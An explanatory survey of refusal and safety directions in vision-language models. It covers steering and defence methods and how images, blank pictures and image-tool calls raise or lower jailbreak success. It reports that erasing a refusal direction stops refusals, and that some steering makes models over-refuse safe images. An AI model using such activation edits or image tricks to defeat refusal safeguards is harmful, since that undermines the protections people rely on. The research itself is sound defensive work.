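# Safety directions in vision-language models, and whether using an image tool shifts a model toward them

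## What is a direction in a model's hidden activations, and what has it to do with refusal?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also receives images, which it converts into vectors and processes alongside text. Developers train most such models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud. While a model processes a request, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden activations. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have found that the activations for requests a model refuses tend to lie further along a certain line than the activations for requests it answers. A safety direction is any such line that researchers use to read or change a model's safety behaviour.

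Early work on refusal dealt only with text. More recently, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported in *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* that several VLMs are harder to trick into harmful answers after calling an image tool (a program that analyses or edits a picture and returns the result). They proposed that the call shifts the model's activations toward a safety direction. To judge whether they are right, we first need to know what the activations are and what shifting them does.

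### From a picture to a hidden state

A typical VLM has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into feature vectors, one for each small patch. A projector maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model, or decoder, then takes the patch vectors together with the text and produces a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an early model of this design, whose projector was a single matrix. Multiplying a patch's features by this matrix gives a vector of the same length as a word embedding, the vector that represents a word at the language model's input. The decoder then processes patches and words in the same way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Qwen2.5-VL, where patch vectors occupy positions in the context like any other token embeddings.

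Tian and colleagues made their internal measurements on Qwen3-VL-8B. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small two-layer network merges each 2 × 2 block of image features into one visual token, which enters at the bottom of the language model as usual. Unlike the design described above, the model also takes features from three levels of the encoder, passes them through separate projectors, and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. The Qwen team took this mechanism from DeepStack, an earlier design, and IBM's Granite uses a variant (*Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, 2026). An image in Qwen3-VL can therefore alter the early layers by a route that text does not have.

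Inside the language model each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The term owes much of its currency to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A layer consists of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. If h(ℓ) is the vector for some token after layer ℓ, then

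h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ),

where a(ℓ) is the output of the attention block and f(ℓ) that of the feed-forward network. The value of h at a given layer and token is a hidden state, or activation. For a sense of scale, *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) gives Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct 36 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 1,000 tokens leaves behind 36,000 such vectors.

Because layers only add to the stream, a hidden state is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the layers have added since (plus, in Qwen3-VL, the extra image features). Elhage and colleagues point out that what one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. A researcher who adds a vector to the stream is doing the same thing a layer does, so the later layers process that vector along with the rest. This makes it possible to change hidden states along a direction while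 the model runs, without changing its weights, which is called activation steering.

Researchers usually look at the last input token's vectors, out of the 36,000. Attention in these models lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token can draw on the whole prompt, including the picture. The model computes the probabilities for the first word of the reply from that token's vector at the final layer. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, traced how information reaches the last token in four LLaVA models. They cut the attention links between chosen groups of tokens, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. General information about the picture passed into the question's tokens in the lower layers, details of the relevant objects followed in the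 middle layers, and the combined result reached the last token in the higher layers. The experiment does not trace a refusal, because it used harmless questions about photographs that could be answered in a word or phrase, but the restriction on attention holds for any input.

The "last token" is normally a formatting marker rather than the user's last word, because a chat model's software wraps the user's message in a template. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, removed the markers that follow the instruction, and the refusal rate for harmful instructions fell from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B. They also found that hidden states at the end of the user's instruction cluster mainly by whether the request is harmful, while those at the final marker cluster mainly by whether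 the model refuses. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, accordingly treat the token just before the reply as the model's "decision state". A direction estimated at one position may therefore not mean the same thing at another.

### Directions and projections

A direction is a vector for which only the orientation matters. By convention, it is scaled to length 1, which makes it a unit vector. The projection of a hidden state onto the direction is how far the state lies along it. With a unit vector, this is the dot product, calculated by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adding the results.

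Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of 4,096, and take the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). Its length is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, as required. The hidden state A = (2, 1) has the projection 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The state B = (1, 3) has the projection 3, so it lies further along u. The state C = (4, −0.5) has the projection 2.4 − 0.4 = 2, the same as A, even though A and C are 2.5 units apart, because the projection only measures position along u. Steering A by one unit along u gives (2.6, 1.8), whose projection is 3. This state has the same projection as B but is still a different state, and the later layers may process the two quite differently.

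A projection of 2 is hard to interpret without reference values. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets the average harmless text prompt at 0 and the average harmful one at 1. In Qwen3-VL-8B, harmful requests to locate something in an image were closer to 0 than matching requests phrased as questions about the image. After fine-tuning, the harmful requests moved toward 1, with requests to locate something moving the most, while benign requests stayed near 0.

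Researchers commonly estimate a direction by subtracting one group's average hidden state from another's, so its meaning depends on which examples are in each group. A harmful-request direction separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. A refusal direction separates inputs the model refuses from inputs it answers. A response-safety direction separates cases by whether a judge found the model's answer safe or unsafe. On easy prompts, a well-trained model refuses harmful requests and answers the rest, so the first two directions are hard to tell apart. The differences appear when the model makes mistakes, such as refusing a harmless request or answering a harmful one.

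### Refusals, jailbreaks and the attack success rate

A refusal is a reply that declines the request. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, such as Zhao and colleagues' example of a question about how to "kill the lights" in a room. A jailbreak is an input designed to get a harmful answer from a model that would refuse the plain request. With a VLM, the image can contain part of the attack. MM-SafetyBench, the test set that Tian and colleagues used, pairs harmful questions with images that either display text or come from the image generator Stable Diffusion.

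The usual measure of vulnerability is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test queries that receive an unsafe answer. Tian and colleagues write it as

ASR = (1/N) × [J(y₁) + J(y₂) + … + J(y_N)],

where yᵢ is the model's final answer to query i, and J(yᵢ) is 1 if a judge finds that answer unsafe and 0 if it does not. They used 202 queries, so one answer more or less moves the ASR by half a percentage point. The judge is itself a language model, which is far cheaper than a panel of people. In the tests with a tool call it received only the final answer, without the exchange that came before, and so the exchange could affect the ASR only by changing what the tested model wrote.

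If a judge labels a fraction a of the safe answers as unsafe and a fraction b of the unsafe answers as safe, a true ASR of p will be measured as a + (1 − a − b)p. With a and b both at 0.1, a true fall of 10 points looks like a fall of 8, which is tolerable. But if the error rates differ between the conditions being compared, say because answers after a tool call tend to be longer or more technical, the judge's errors alone can create or hide a difference. Tian and colleagues list their reliance on one main judge as a limitation.

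A low ASR also doesn't imply a high refusal rate. Suppose 100 harmful queries produce 60 refusals, 25 harmless answers and 15 unsafe ones. The ASR is 15% and the refusal rate is 60%. Some of the 25 harmless answers may give warnings or suggest a lawful alternative, but others may miss the point because the model misread the picture. If a change to the set-up makes the model misread more pictures, the ASR can fall to 5% without any more refusals, and a refusal direction would not explain that fall.

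Refusals need to be counted separately. Zhao and colleagues searched replies for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", and Joad and colleagues used WildGuard, a classifier that labels replies as refusals or compliance. Models also need to be tested on harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get the best possible attack success rate (ASR), zero.

### The single-direction result of 2024

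*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea that refusal has a direction. The researchers studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and in each they found one direction in the residual stream that affected refusal. Erasing it from the hidden states while the model ran stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones. They tested this on 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions and scored refusal and safety separately, which guards against confusing the two.

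Erasing a direction tests whether the model still refuses without it. In the example with two numbers, erasing u from A = (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has zero projection on u and is unchanged at right angles to u. The adding and erasing tests cover each other's weaknesses. Adding a large enough vector might disturb a model into refusing regardless of what the vector represents, and erasing one might break something that refusal only incidentally depends on. If adding a direction causes refusals and erasing it prevents them, its role in refusal is harder to explain away.

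Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, have since qualified this result by finding whole families of directions that can control refusal. The experiments behind the result also concerned language models working on text. Qwen3-VL was built from a text model, Qwen3, whose weights were frozen only in the first stage of multimodal training. The next stage updated the encoder, merger and language model together on about a trillion tokens. A refusal direction might well survive this training, but it might also rotate or weaken, and only measurements on the VLM itself can show which happened.

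### Three things that "explains" can mean

People who say that a direction explains refusal may mean only that it predicts refusal. The projection onto that direction, measured before the reply begins, predicts better than chance whether the model will refuse. This is useful for monitoring, but it is a correlation. If the harmful prompts in a test share vocabulary that the harmless ones lack, a direction that tracks vocabulary will predict refusals very well on that test, but not when harmful requests are worded differently.

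A stronger claim is that changing activations along the direction alters the model's behaviour. Both of the tests by Arditi and colleagues provide evidence on this, as does steering in general. A positive result shows that the later layers respond to the direction. It doesn't show how the model ordinarily arrives at a refusal, because an added vector can push hidden states to places where no real prompt would put them. Joad and colleagues steered with directions estimated from 11 sets of prompts. Many of these directions pointed well apart, yet each produced much the same balance of refusal and over-refusal. If that many directions pass the test, passing it cannot identify the one that the model relies on. Joad and colleagues say that their interventions are not meant to establish causal mediation.

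The strongest claim is causal mediation, which means that something in the input normally changes the projection, and the changed projection changes the reply. A direct test for a tool call would make the call, hold the projection at the value it would have had without the call, and measure how much of the fall in ASR disappears. Any part that disappears was due to the change in the projection. Erasure is closer to this test than addition is, because it removes something the model itself produced. But it removes the component for every prompt, so it can show that refusal depends on the component without showing that a modest shift in it explains the difference between two conditions.

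Tian and colleagues distinguish a direction that predicts safe and unsafe answers from one that is "behaviorally active" when they inject it. They report evidence for both, but call the result partial support for mediation rather than a complete proof. Their explanation of the lower attack success rate (ASR) still requires the model to use the direction on its own, because nobody injects it when the model calls a tool.

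## How is a safety direction found in a vision-language model?

Most safety directions come from the subtraction of averages mentioned earlier. A researcher runs two contrasting groups of prompts through the model, records one token's hidden state at one layer for each prompt, and subtracts the second group's average from the first group's. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, define it in effect as

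v(ℓ) = mean of h(ℓ) over group 1 − mean of h(ℓ) over group 2,

with h(ℓ) taken at the last token. This vector is the difference in means, which researchers usually scale to length 1.

Averaging removes much of what is specific to individual prompts, such as their topic or length, because these vary within both groups. Any accidental difference between the groups, such as the shared vocabulary in the earlier example, becomes part of the vector.

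### A worked example

Suppose again that each hidden state has only two numbers. Three harmful requests that the model refused have the states (3, 4), (5, 4) and (4, 7), and three harmless requests that it answered have the states (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 4), whose length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the unit vector is u = (0.6, 0.8).

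The refused requests have projections of 5.0, 6.2 and 8.0 on u, and the answered ones have 2.2, 1.2 and 0.8. The groups separate perfectly, but this is weak evidence because u was computed from the same six states. A fair test needs held-out prompts, which were not used to compute u. Suppose two new refused requests have the states (2, 3) and (4, 4), with projections of 3.6 and 5.6, and two new answered ones have the states (1, 1) and (5, 1), with projections of 1.4 and 3.8. The AUC is the chance that a random member of one class scores above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Here the refused request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a refused and an answered request, so the AUC is 0.75.

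The AUC depends only on how the projections are ranked, so adding 10 to every projection would leave it at 0.75. Testing a direction this way doesn't require picking a threshold, but a direction can have a high AUC even when every state projects far onto the "refuse" side.

Even a direction with a good AUC or a successful steering experiment needs to be compared with control directions. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) uses random directions and directions built from shuffled labels. A shuffled-label direction is computed from the same prompts by the same subtraction, but with the prompts assigned to the two groups at random. If it works nearly as well as the real direction, the contrast between the groups contributed little to the result.

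### Choosing the layer and the token

The subtraction gives a different vector at every layer, so researchers usually compute and compare them all. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Tian and colleagues got their best held-out AUC at layer 22 when the model answered directly (0.850) and at layer 27 after a tool call (0.942). When selecting a direction, they excluded layers beyond 80% of the model's depth. The last layers call for caution partly because a direction found there may do little more than track the first word of the reply, which is almost determined by then.

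If researchers use the same held-out prompts to pick the best of 36 layers and to report its AUC, the reported AUC will be somewhat too high, because the highest of 36 noisy figures is partly due to chance. A separate validation set, used only for choosing, avoids this problem, and Tian and colleagues used one for their steering experiments.

Most of these studies use the last input token, for the reasons given earlier. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports that steering text activations at late positions can suppress the image's contribution, which is a drawback when the decision should depend on the image. The paper's method therefore also computes a reference shift from images without text, by contrasting images that a chosen rule forbids with images that it allows.

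### Linear probes and principal components

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. It learns one weight for each number in the hidden state, and the list of weights can serve as a direction. Zou and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, using 80% of their data for training and the rest for testing.

A probe's direction can differ considerably from the difference in means, because it also depends on how much the states vary inside each group. In the example above, suppose that the first number had a variance of 9 within both groups and the second a variance of 1, with no correlation between them. For bell-shaped groups, the best linear classifier divides the gap in each number by that number's variance, which gives (3/9, 4/1), or about (0.08, 1.00) as a unit vector. The first number has a weight of only 0.08, compared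 with 0.6 in the difference in means. The probe would be the better detector, but not necessarily the better vector for steering, since the later layers may well use the first number.

Probes also overfit easily. With 200 prompts and 4,096 numbers per state, a probe can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, a blog post about counting and spatial questions rather than safety, addresses this by compressing the states before training the probe. In its tests, steering with a difference in means improved results by 7.6% on average, compared with 3.9% for probe weights and 6.0% for vectors from sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a few active features out of many thousands.

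Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. It finds the line along which the states vary most, then the line at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. When the contrast of interest is also the largest source of variation, the first component nearly coincides with the difference in means, as it did for Tian and colleagues after a tool call. But the contrast of interest is not always the largest source of variation. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied PCA to LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first component separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, while the second separated the harmful inputs that the model refused from those that it answered. Anyone who kept only the first component could easily have mistaken a harmful-request direction for a refusal direction.

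### Two meanings of "safe"

A direction's meaning depends on the two groups used to find it. The table lists these groups for four methods: ShiftDC (Zou and colleagues); JRS-Rem (Wei and colleagues); MARS, introduced in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026); and the method used in the image-tool study.

| Method | Average of | Minus the average of | A larger projection means | Kind of direction |
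|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShiftDC (Zou and colleagues) | harmless text requests | harmful text requests | the request looks more harmless | harmful-request, with the sign reversed |
| JRS-Rem (Wei and colleagues) | harmful inputs that the model answered | harmful inputs that it refused | the input resembles successful jailbreaks | refusal, with the sign reversed |
| MARS (D'Incà and colleagues) | harmful text requests that the model refused | harmless text requests that it answered | the input resembles refused harmful text | refusal and harmful-request mixed |
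| Image-tool study (Tian and colleagues) | cases with a safe answer | cases with an unsafe answer | the answer is more likely to be safe | response-safety |

ShiftDC and the image-tool study both call one end of their direction "safe", but the word has nearly opposite meanings in the two papers. In ShiftDC, a harmful request that moves toward "safe" looks more like a harmless one, so the model has less reason to refuse it. Zou and colleagues found that such moves went with a higher attack success rate (ASR). In the image-tool study, a move toward "safe" means that the model's answer is more likely to pass the judge, which predicts a lower ASR. A plainly harmful request that the model recognises and refuses should therefore have a low projection on the ShiftDC direction and a high one on the direction of Tian and colleagues. The finding that images push activations toward "safe" and make models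 easier to jailbreak is thus consistent with the finding that tool calls push activations toward "safe" and make models harder to jailbreak.

JRS-Rem isolates refusal best, because every input in both groups is harmful and only the model's behaviour differs. The MARS groups differ in both harm and refusal, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show which the vector represents. There is some reason to read the MARS vector as mostly a refusal direction, because D'Incà and colleagues record their states at the final formatting marker, where Zhao and colleagues had earlier found that states cluster mainly by refusal. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* uses only harmless questions, comparing those the model answered with those it refused, where the picture did not contain enough information for an answer.

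### MARS: taking the direction from text

Collections of harmful text are easy to find, but harmful images are harder to collect, so it would help if a direction estimated from text alone also worked on images. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) gives some evidence that it could, because refusal directions estimated separately for each input format, such as text or images, were highly similar in all three models tested. But two parallel directions can still start from different points, and this was the main difficulty for D'Incà and colleagues.

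They began with 100 harmful instructions and 100 harmless ones, all in text. They dropped any harmful instruction that the model answered and any harmless one that it refused, and took the difference in means d at every layer. To steer, they first used the formula

h′ = h + α(h · d)d,

where d has length 1 and α sets the strength. The change is proportional to the projection that the state already has. With α = 1, a projection of 2 becomes 4, and one of −2 becomes −4. In principle this strengthens whichever way the model was already leaning.

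The researchers then asked three models to caption safe and unsafe images from a dataset called ViSU. Steering at the great majority of layers made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the text direction carried over to images. Steering also made them refuse many safe images. Gemma 3 4B refused 96.4% of them when steered at layer 10. Raising α made the models refuse more unsafe images, but Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 also refused more safe ones, and accuracy fell on MMMU-Pro, an exam-style test with questions about images.

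D'Incà and colleagues found the cause when they plotted the hidden states of 100 safe and 100 unsafe images in Gemma 3. Both groups had large projections on the refusal direction because all the images shared a component that happened to lie along it. The formula amplified that component regardless of what the picture showed.

To correct this, they estimate the common part and subtract it. They run randomly coloured images, which have the form of a picture but no content, through the model and average the resulting states. In the earlier example with u = (0.6, 0.8), suppose the coloured images average (8, 8), an ordinary photograph gives (7.5, 8) and a violent one gives (9, 10). The projections onto u are 11.2, 10.9 and 13.4, all far above the 6.4 of the average refused text. After subtracting (8, 8), the ordinary photograph has a projection of −0.3 and the violent one 2.2.

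The violent photograph already ranked above the ordinary one before the subtraction, and by the same margin, so re-centring does not change the AUC of the projection. It does provide a usable zero point. D'Incà and colleagues report that their "separation score" rises after re-centring, but that score uses cosine similarity, which divides each projection by the length of the state. Subtracting a large shared component shortens all the states, and this alone can spread the cosines apart, so the steering results are better evidence that the method works.

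With a zero point in place, MARS steers only when the re-centred projection is positive. The size of the step is r, the distance from the re-centred state to the nearer of the two text averages, the refused one and the accepted one. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the rule comes to

h′ = h + r·d if the re-centred projection is above 0, and h′ = h otherwise.

The original formulas also contain the projection, but it cancels out. Two states at the same distance from the text averages therefore get the same step, even if one is just above zero and the other far above it. The gate works as a yes-or-no classifier, with the coloured images as its threshold. The radius r is meant to keep the steered state in a region that the text examples cover, but it also gives a bigger push to states far from both averages. MARS applies the step at every position in the input, and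 then only to the first token of the reply.

D'Incà and colleagues choose a layer by adding up three scores, all computed from text. The first is the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and another direction estimated from fresh prompts. The second is the accuracy of classifying fresh prompts as safe or unsafe according to which average they are nearer to. The third is how far harmless prompts lie on the accepting side of the midpoint between the averages. The table shows the selected layers and the results, in per cent, before and after steering. MMMU is another exam-style test of image understanding.

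| Model | Layer | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 26 | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 22 | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 25 | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 23 | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22 | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

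On MM-SafetyBench, the test set of the image-tool study, MARS raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 46.3% to 85.3%. The direction also raised refusal rates on harmful video clips paired with innocent-looking prompts, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL 3.5. LLaVA 1.5, an older model, refused only 33 of the 100 harmful instructions, but the direction found in it still added about 30 points to its refusal rates on two image benchmarks.

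Tests with parts of the method removed show where the gains come from. Without re-centring, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images. Eight coloured images did almost as well as the usual 128. Steering every layer instead of one cut the refusal of unsafe images to below 1% in Gemma 3 and Molmo2, so choosing a layer is an important part of the method. The gate mattered less, since removing it hardly changed refusals and lowered MMMU-Pro scores by roughly two points or less.

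The largest drop is in the last row of the table, where Qwen3.5 lost 12.6 points on MMMU and 11.1 on MMMU-Pro. D'Incà and colleagues describe this as modest over-refusal. The same model refused only 0.6% of the safe ViSU images, so captioning ordinary photographs did not reveal the problem. InternVL 3.5, by contrast, refused about one in ten safe images.

The refusal rates are also based on matching stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On HADES, a set of harmful images with jailbreak prompts, 88.3% of InternVL 3.5's replies under MARS contained such a phrase, but a separate safety classifier rated only 79.8% of the replies safe. So at least 8.5% of the replies contained a refusal phrase but were rated unsafe. Some steered models seem to apologise and then help anyway, though the classifier may instead be wrong about these replies.

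### HiddenDetect: reading refusal words layer by layer

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) derived a refusal direction from vocabulary, without averaging two groups of hidden states. They collected models' replies to harmful prompts with images and listed common refusal words, such as "sorry". They then multiplied the last token's hidden state at each layer by the unembedding matrix, the weights a language model uses to turn its final hidden state into a score for every possible next token. At an earlier layer, this multiplication shows which words already score highest. Whenever a new refusal-related word appeared among a layer's five highest-scoring words, the researchers added it to the list, and they stopped when few new ones turned up.

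The refusal vector r has a 1 for each token on the list and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The refusal signal at layer ℓ is the cosine similarity

F(ℓ) = cos(W h(ℓ), r),

where W is the unembedding matrix. Leaving aside the division by length, this is a projection like the others. Adding up the scores of the listed tokens gives the same number as a dot product between the hidden state and the sum of those tokens' rows in W. The published list has 20 tokens. It includes "sorry" and "unfortunately", but also "criminal", "deadly" and "illegal", so the signal responds to harmful subject matter as well as to refusal.

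Jiang and colleagues needed only six safe and six unsafe prompts to choose the layers. They subtracted the average signal for the safe prompts from that for the unsafe ones, and found that the gap grew in the middle layers and shrank toward the end. They kept the range from the first to the last layer whose gap was larger than the final layer's, which was layers 16 to 29 in LLaVA-1.6-7B. HiddenDetect scores a prompt by the area under its signal curve over these layers, and flags it if the score passes a threshold.

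The choice of layers made a large difference. On images that display harmful instructions as text, the AUC was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502 with all layers except the chosen ones. Multiplying the weights of layers 16 to 29 by 1.2 raised refusals from 33 to 49 on harmless queries containing suspicious words. This suggests that these layers take part in refusal, although Jiang and colleagues give no figures for scaling other layers.

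On MM-SafetyBench, HiddenDetect reached an AUC of 0.997 with LLaVA-1.6 and 0.910 with Qwen-VL. These figures probably overstate how well the method detects harm. The harmful examples came from MM-SafetyBench and the harmless ones from MM-Vet, an ordinary test of visual skills. The two datasets differ in wording and picture style, so a score could separate them well without responding to harm. On XSTest, a text-only suite that supplies both the harmful and the harmless prompts, the AUC was lower, at 0.868 for LLaVA-1.6 and 0.762 for Qwen-VL. The drop can't all be due to removing the mismatch between datasets, because XSTest was designed to catch needless refusals and is harder in other ways.

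Jiang and colleagues also used the signal to study how refusal develops from layer to layer. Direct harmful requests produced a strong signal throughout, even when paired with a matching generated image. Indirect, jailbreak-style versions produced a weaker signal that peaked later, and adding a generated image delayed the peak further. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came later. The researchers suggest that the model first has to combine image and text to recover the request, which leaves fewer layers for a refusal to form. This evidence is correlational, and because the later peaks were also weaker, it doesn't show whether the delay or the weakness makes attacks succeed. The delay seems to depend on how the text is worded as well as on the image, since direct requests kept their strong signal even with an image.

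## What does adding an image do to the model's safety representations?

Adding a picture to a harmful request can make a VLM much more likely to answer it, even if the picture is blank. Liu, Shang and colleagues measured this in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, using 1,110 requests from the VLSafe dataset. The texts are openly malicious, and the pictures are harmless and not needed for an answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the requests without the pictures and 61.5% with them. The figure was 56.9% with blank images but only 5.5% with written captions in place of the pictures, so the content the pictures add cannot explain the rise.

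Liu and colleagues then reduced each last-token state at the final layer to its first two principal components. Inputs with an image lay clearly apart from inputs without one in all three models they tested. In their explanation, the language model learned to refuse from text, and an image moves its hidden states out of the region where that training applies. Their remedy, CMRM, estimates the shift from an image without content and takes it away:

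h′ = h(image) + α[h(text) − h(blank)],

where the three states belong to the request with its own image, with no image and with a meaningless one. (The paper's final formula has the opposite sign, which would enlarge the shift. The sign here follows its derivation.) With α = 1 and a separate correction for each request, unsafe answers fell from 61.5% to 3.2%. For blank images they fell to 1.2%, but that is close to guaranteed, because the formula then turns the blank-image state back into the text-only one.

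Removing the whole shift may also remove information the model needs to interpret the image, because the model can only describe an image that changes its hidden states. Liu and colleagues report that CMRM lowered the model's score on ScienceQA, a test of school science, by only two points. When Wei and colleagues ran their own version of CMRM on the same model, its score fell by 19 points on ScienceQA and by more than half on MME, a test of visual perception and reasoning. Two research groups have tried to find the part of the shift that weakens refusal, but they disagree about what it represents.

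### ShiftDC: the image makes the request look harmless

Zou and colleagues paired each image prompt with a text version in which a caption replaced the picture. The tested model wrote each caption with the request in its input, so the two versions had roughly the same content. The 160 harmful instructions came from MM-SafetyBench and the 160 harmless ones from LLaVA-Instruct-80k, a set of ordinary questions about images. In the harmful prompts, the harm is in the picture rather than the wording, as when a request for help making "this product" accompanies a picture of a bomb.

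Zou and colleagues trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. In the middle layers, the probes were about 90% accurate on the text versions of the prompts but only about 65% accurate on the image versions. When the text-trained probes were applied to image inputs, accuracy was about 60%, because they classed most inputs as safe, including about 95% of the harmless ones and about 70% of the harmful ones. *Internal Activation Revision* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in probes on individual attention heads. Most of these probes carried over from one text dataset to another, but nearly all fell to chance accuracy on prompts with images.

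A text-trained probe can fail simply because images shift every state by the same amount, as in the MARS example with coloured images. The 65% result is harder to explain by such a shift, because that probe learned its threshold from image inputs. It suggests that the last token's state contained less usable information about harm, or at least less that a linear probe could find with 256 distinct training instructions. The common shift may also differ between models, since it pointed toward refusal in Gemma 3 but toward the harmless side here.

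Zou and colleagues next compared the average image-induced shift with their harmful-request direction, which points from harmful text to harmless text. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for prompts that got past the model's refusals and below 0.2 for prompts that the model refused. They describe this as a positive correlation between the shift and the attack success rate (ASR), but the plot has only four points per model, each a group average. The successful prompts have an ASR of 100% and the refused prompts 0% by definition, and the third group combines them. Only the fourth group, harmful text paired with blank images, is a separate test. It also had a positive cosine similarity and some successful attacks.

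ShiftDC, the method they built on this finding, splits the image-induced shift in two. Let m = h(image) − h(caption) be the shift for one request, and let s be the harmful-request direction scaled to length 1. The safety-relevant part is the projection of m onto s, and the method subtracts only that part:

h′ = h(image) − (m · s)s.

Suppose s = (0.8, 0.6), the captioned request has the state (1, 1), and the request with its picture has the state (3.2, 1.4). The difference between the two states is m = (2.2, 0.4), and m · s = 2. The safety-relevant part of m is 2s = (1.6, 1.2). The rest, (0.6, −0.8), is at right angles to s and should hold what the model has learned from the picture. Subtracting the safety-relevant part from the state with the picture gives (1.6, 0.2), whose projection on s is 1.4, the same as the captioned request's.

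This comes close to the mediation test outlined earlier, because it keeps the image but sets the projection to its value without one. If the projection is what weakens refusal, the ASR should fall to the level of the captioned prompts. Zou and colleagues also tested captions as a separate defence, so the two can be compared. The table gives the ASR of LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench, in per cent.

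| Type of image | With the image | With a caption instead | With the image and ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 45.4 | 40.3 | 38.0 |
| Harmful words displayed as an image | 69.3 | 43.0 | 39.7 |
| Both together | 70.5 | 48.8 | 43.6 |

ShiftDC removed the whole difference in attack success rate (ASR) between image and caption inputs, and lowered the rate two to five points further. Scores on two tests of visual skill hardly changed. The result supports a causal role for the component, although the overshoot suggests that the correction does more than undo the effect of the image. The ASR here counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so it is a better measure of how often the model refuses than of how harmful its answers are.

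### JRS-Rem: the model detects the harm but answers anyway

Wei and colleagues object to prompts whose harm is only in the picture. When someone rewrites a request to hack into devices as "perform this activity" and adds an image, either change could cause the failure. Harms such as fraud are also hard to identify from a picture. The caption-matched pairs address part of this objection, since both versions have the same rewritten wording and the model itself supplied the caption. But writing a caption gives the model many tokens in which to work out what a picture shows, and it may not have done so by the last token of the image prompt.

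Wei and colleagues used prompts whose text stays openly harmful, drawn from MM-SafetyBench and HADES, and 3,000 harmless prompts from the LLaVA training data. Besides computing the principal components described earlier, they trained probes to sort hidden states into three classes: harmless inputs, harmful inputs that the model refused, and harmful inputs that it answered. The probes classified states from the middle and deep layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B almost perfectly. The models therefore represent jailbroken inputs differently from harmless ones, even though they answer both. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse.

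They also found safety warnings in a substantial fraction of the jailbroken answers. One answer gives instructions for hacking and ends with a reminder that hacking is illegal. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the list of warning phrases includes not only "illegal" and "unethical" but also "please note that" and "it is important to note", which appear in all sorts of answers. A warning at the end of an answer also comes after the model has processed its own harmful text, so it doesn't show that the model had detected the harm before it began to reply, when a refusal would normally start.

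To measure what the image contributes, Wei and colleagues used their direction d, which runs from refused to jailbroken inputs. The jailbreak-related shift is

s = [h(image and text) − h(text alone)] · d,

with d scaled to length 1. Dividing s by the length of the whole image-induced shift gives a cosine, which tended to be above 0.3 for jailbroken inputs and below 0.1 for harmless ones. Jailbroken inputs would score higher on the prompts used to compute d almost by construction. However, a direction computed from HADES also gave larger shifts for jailbroken inputs on MM-SafetyBench, on prompts with the harm only in the image and on several adversarial attacks.

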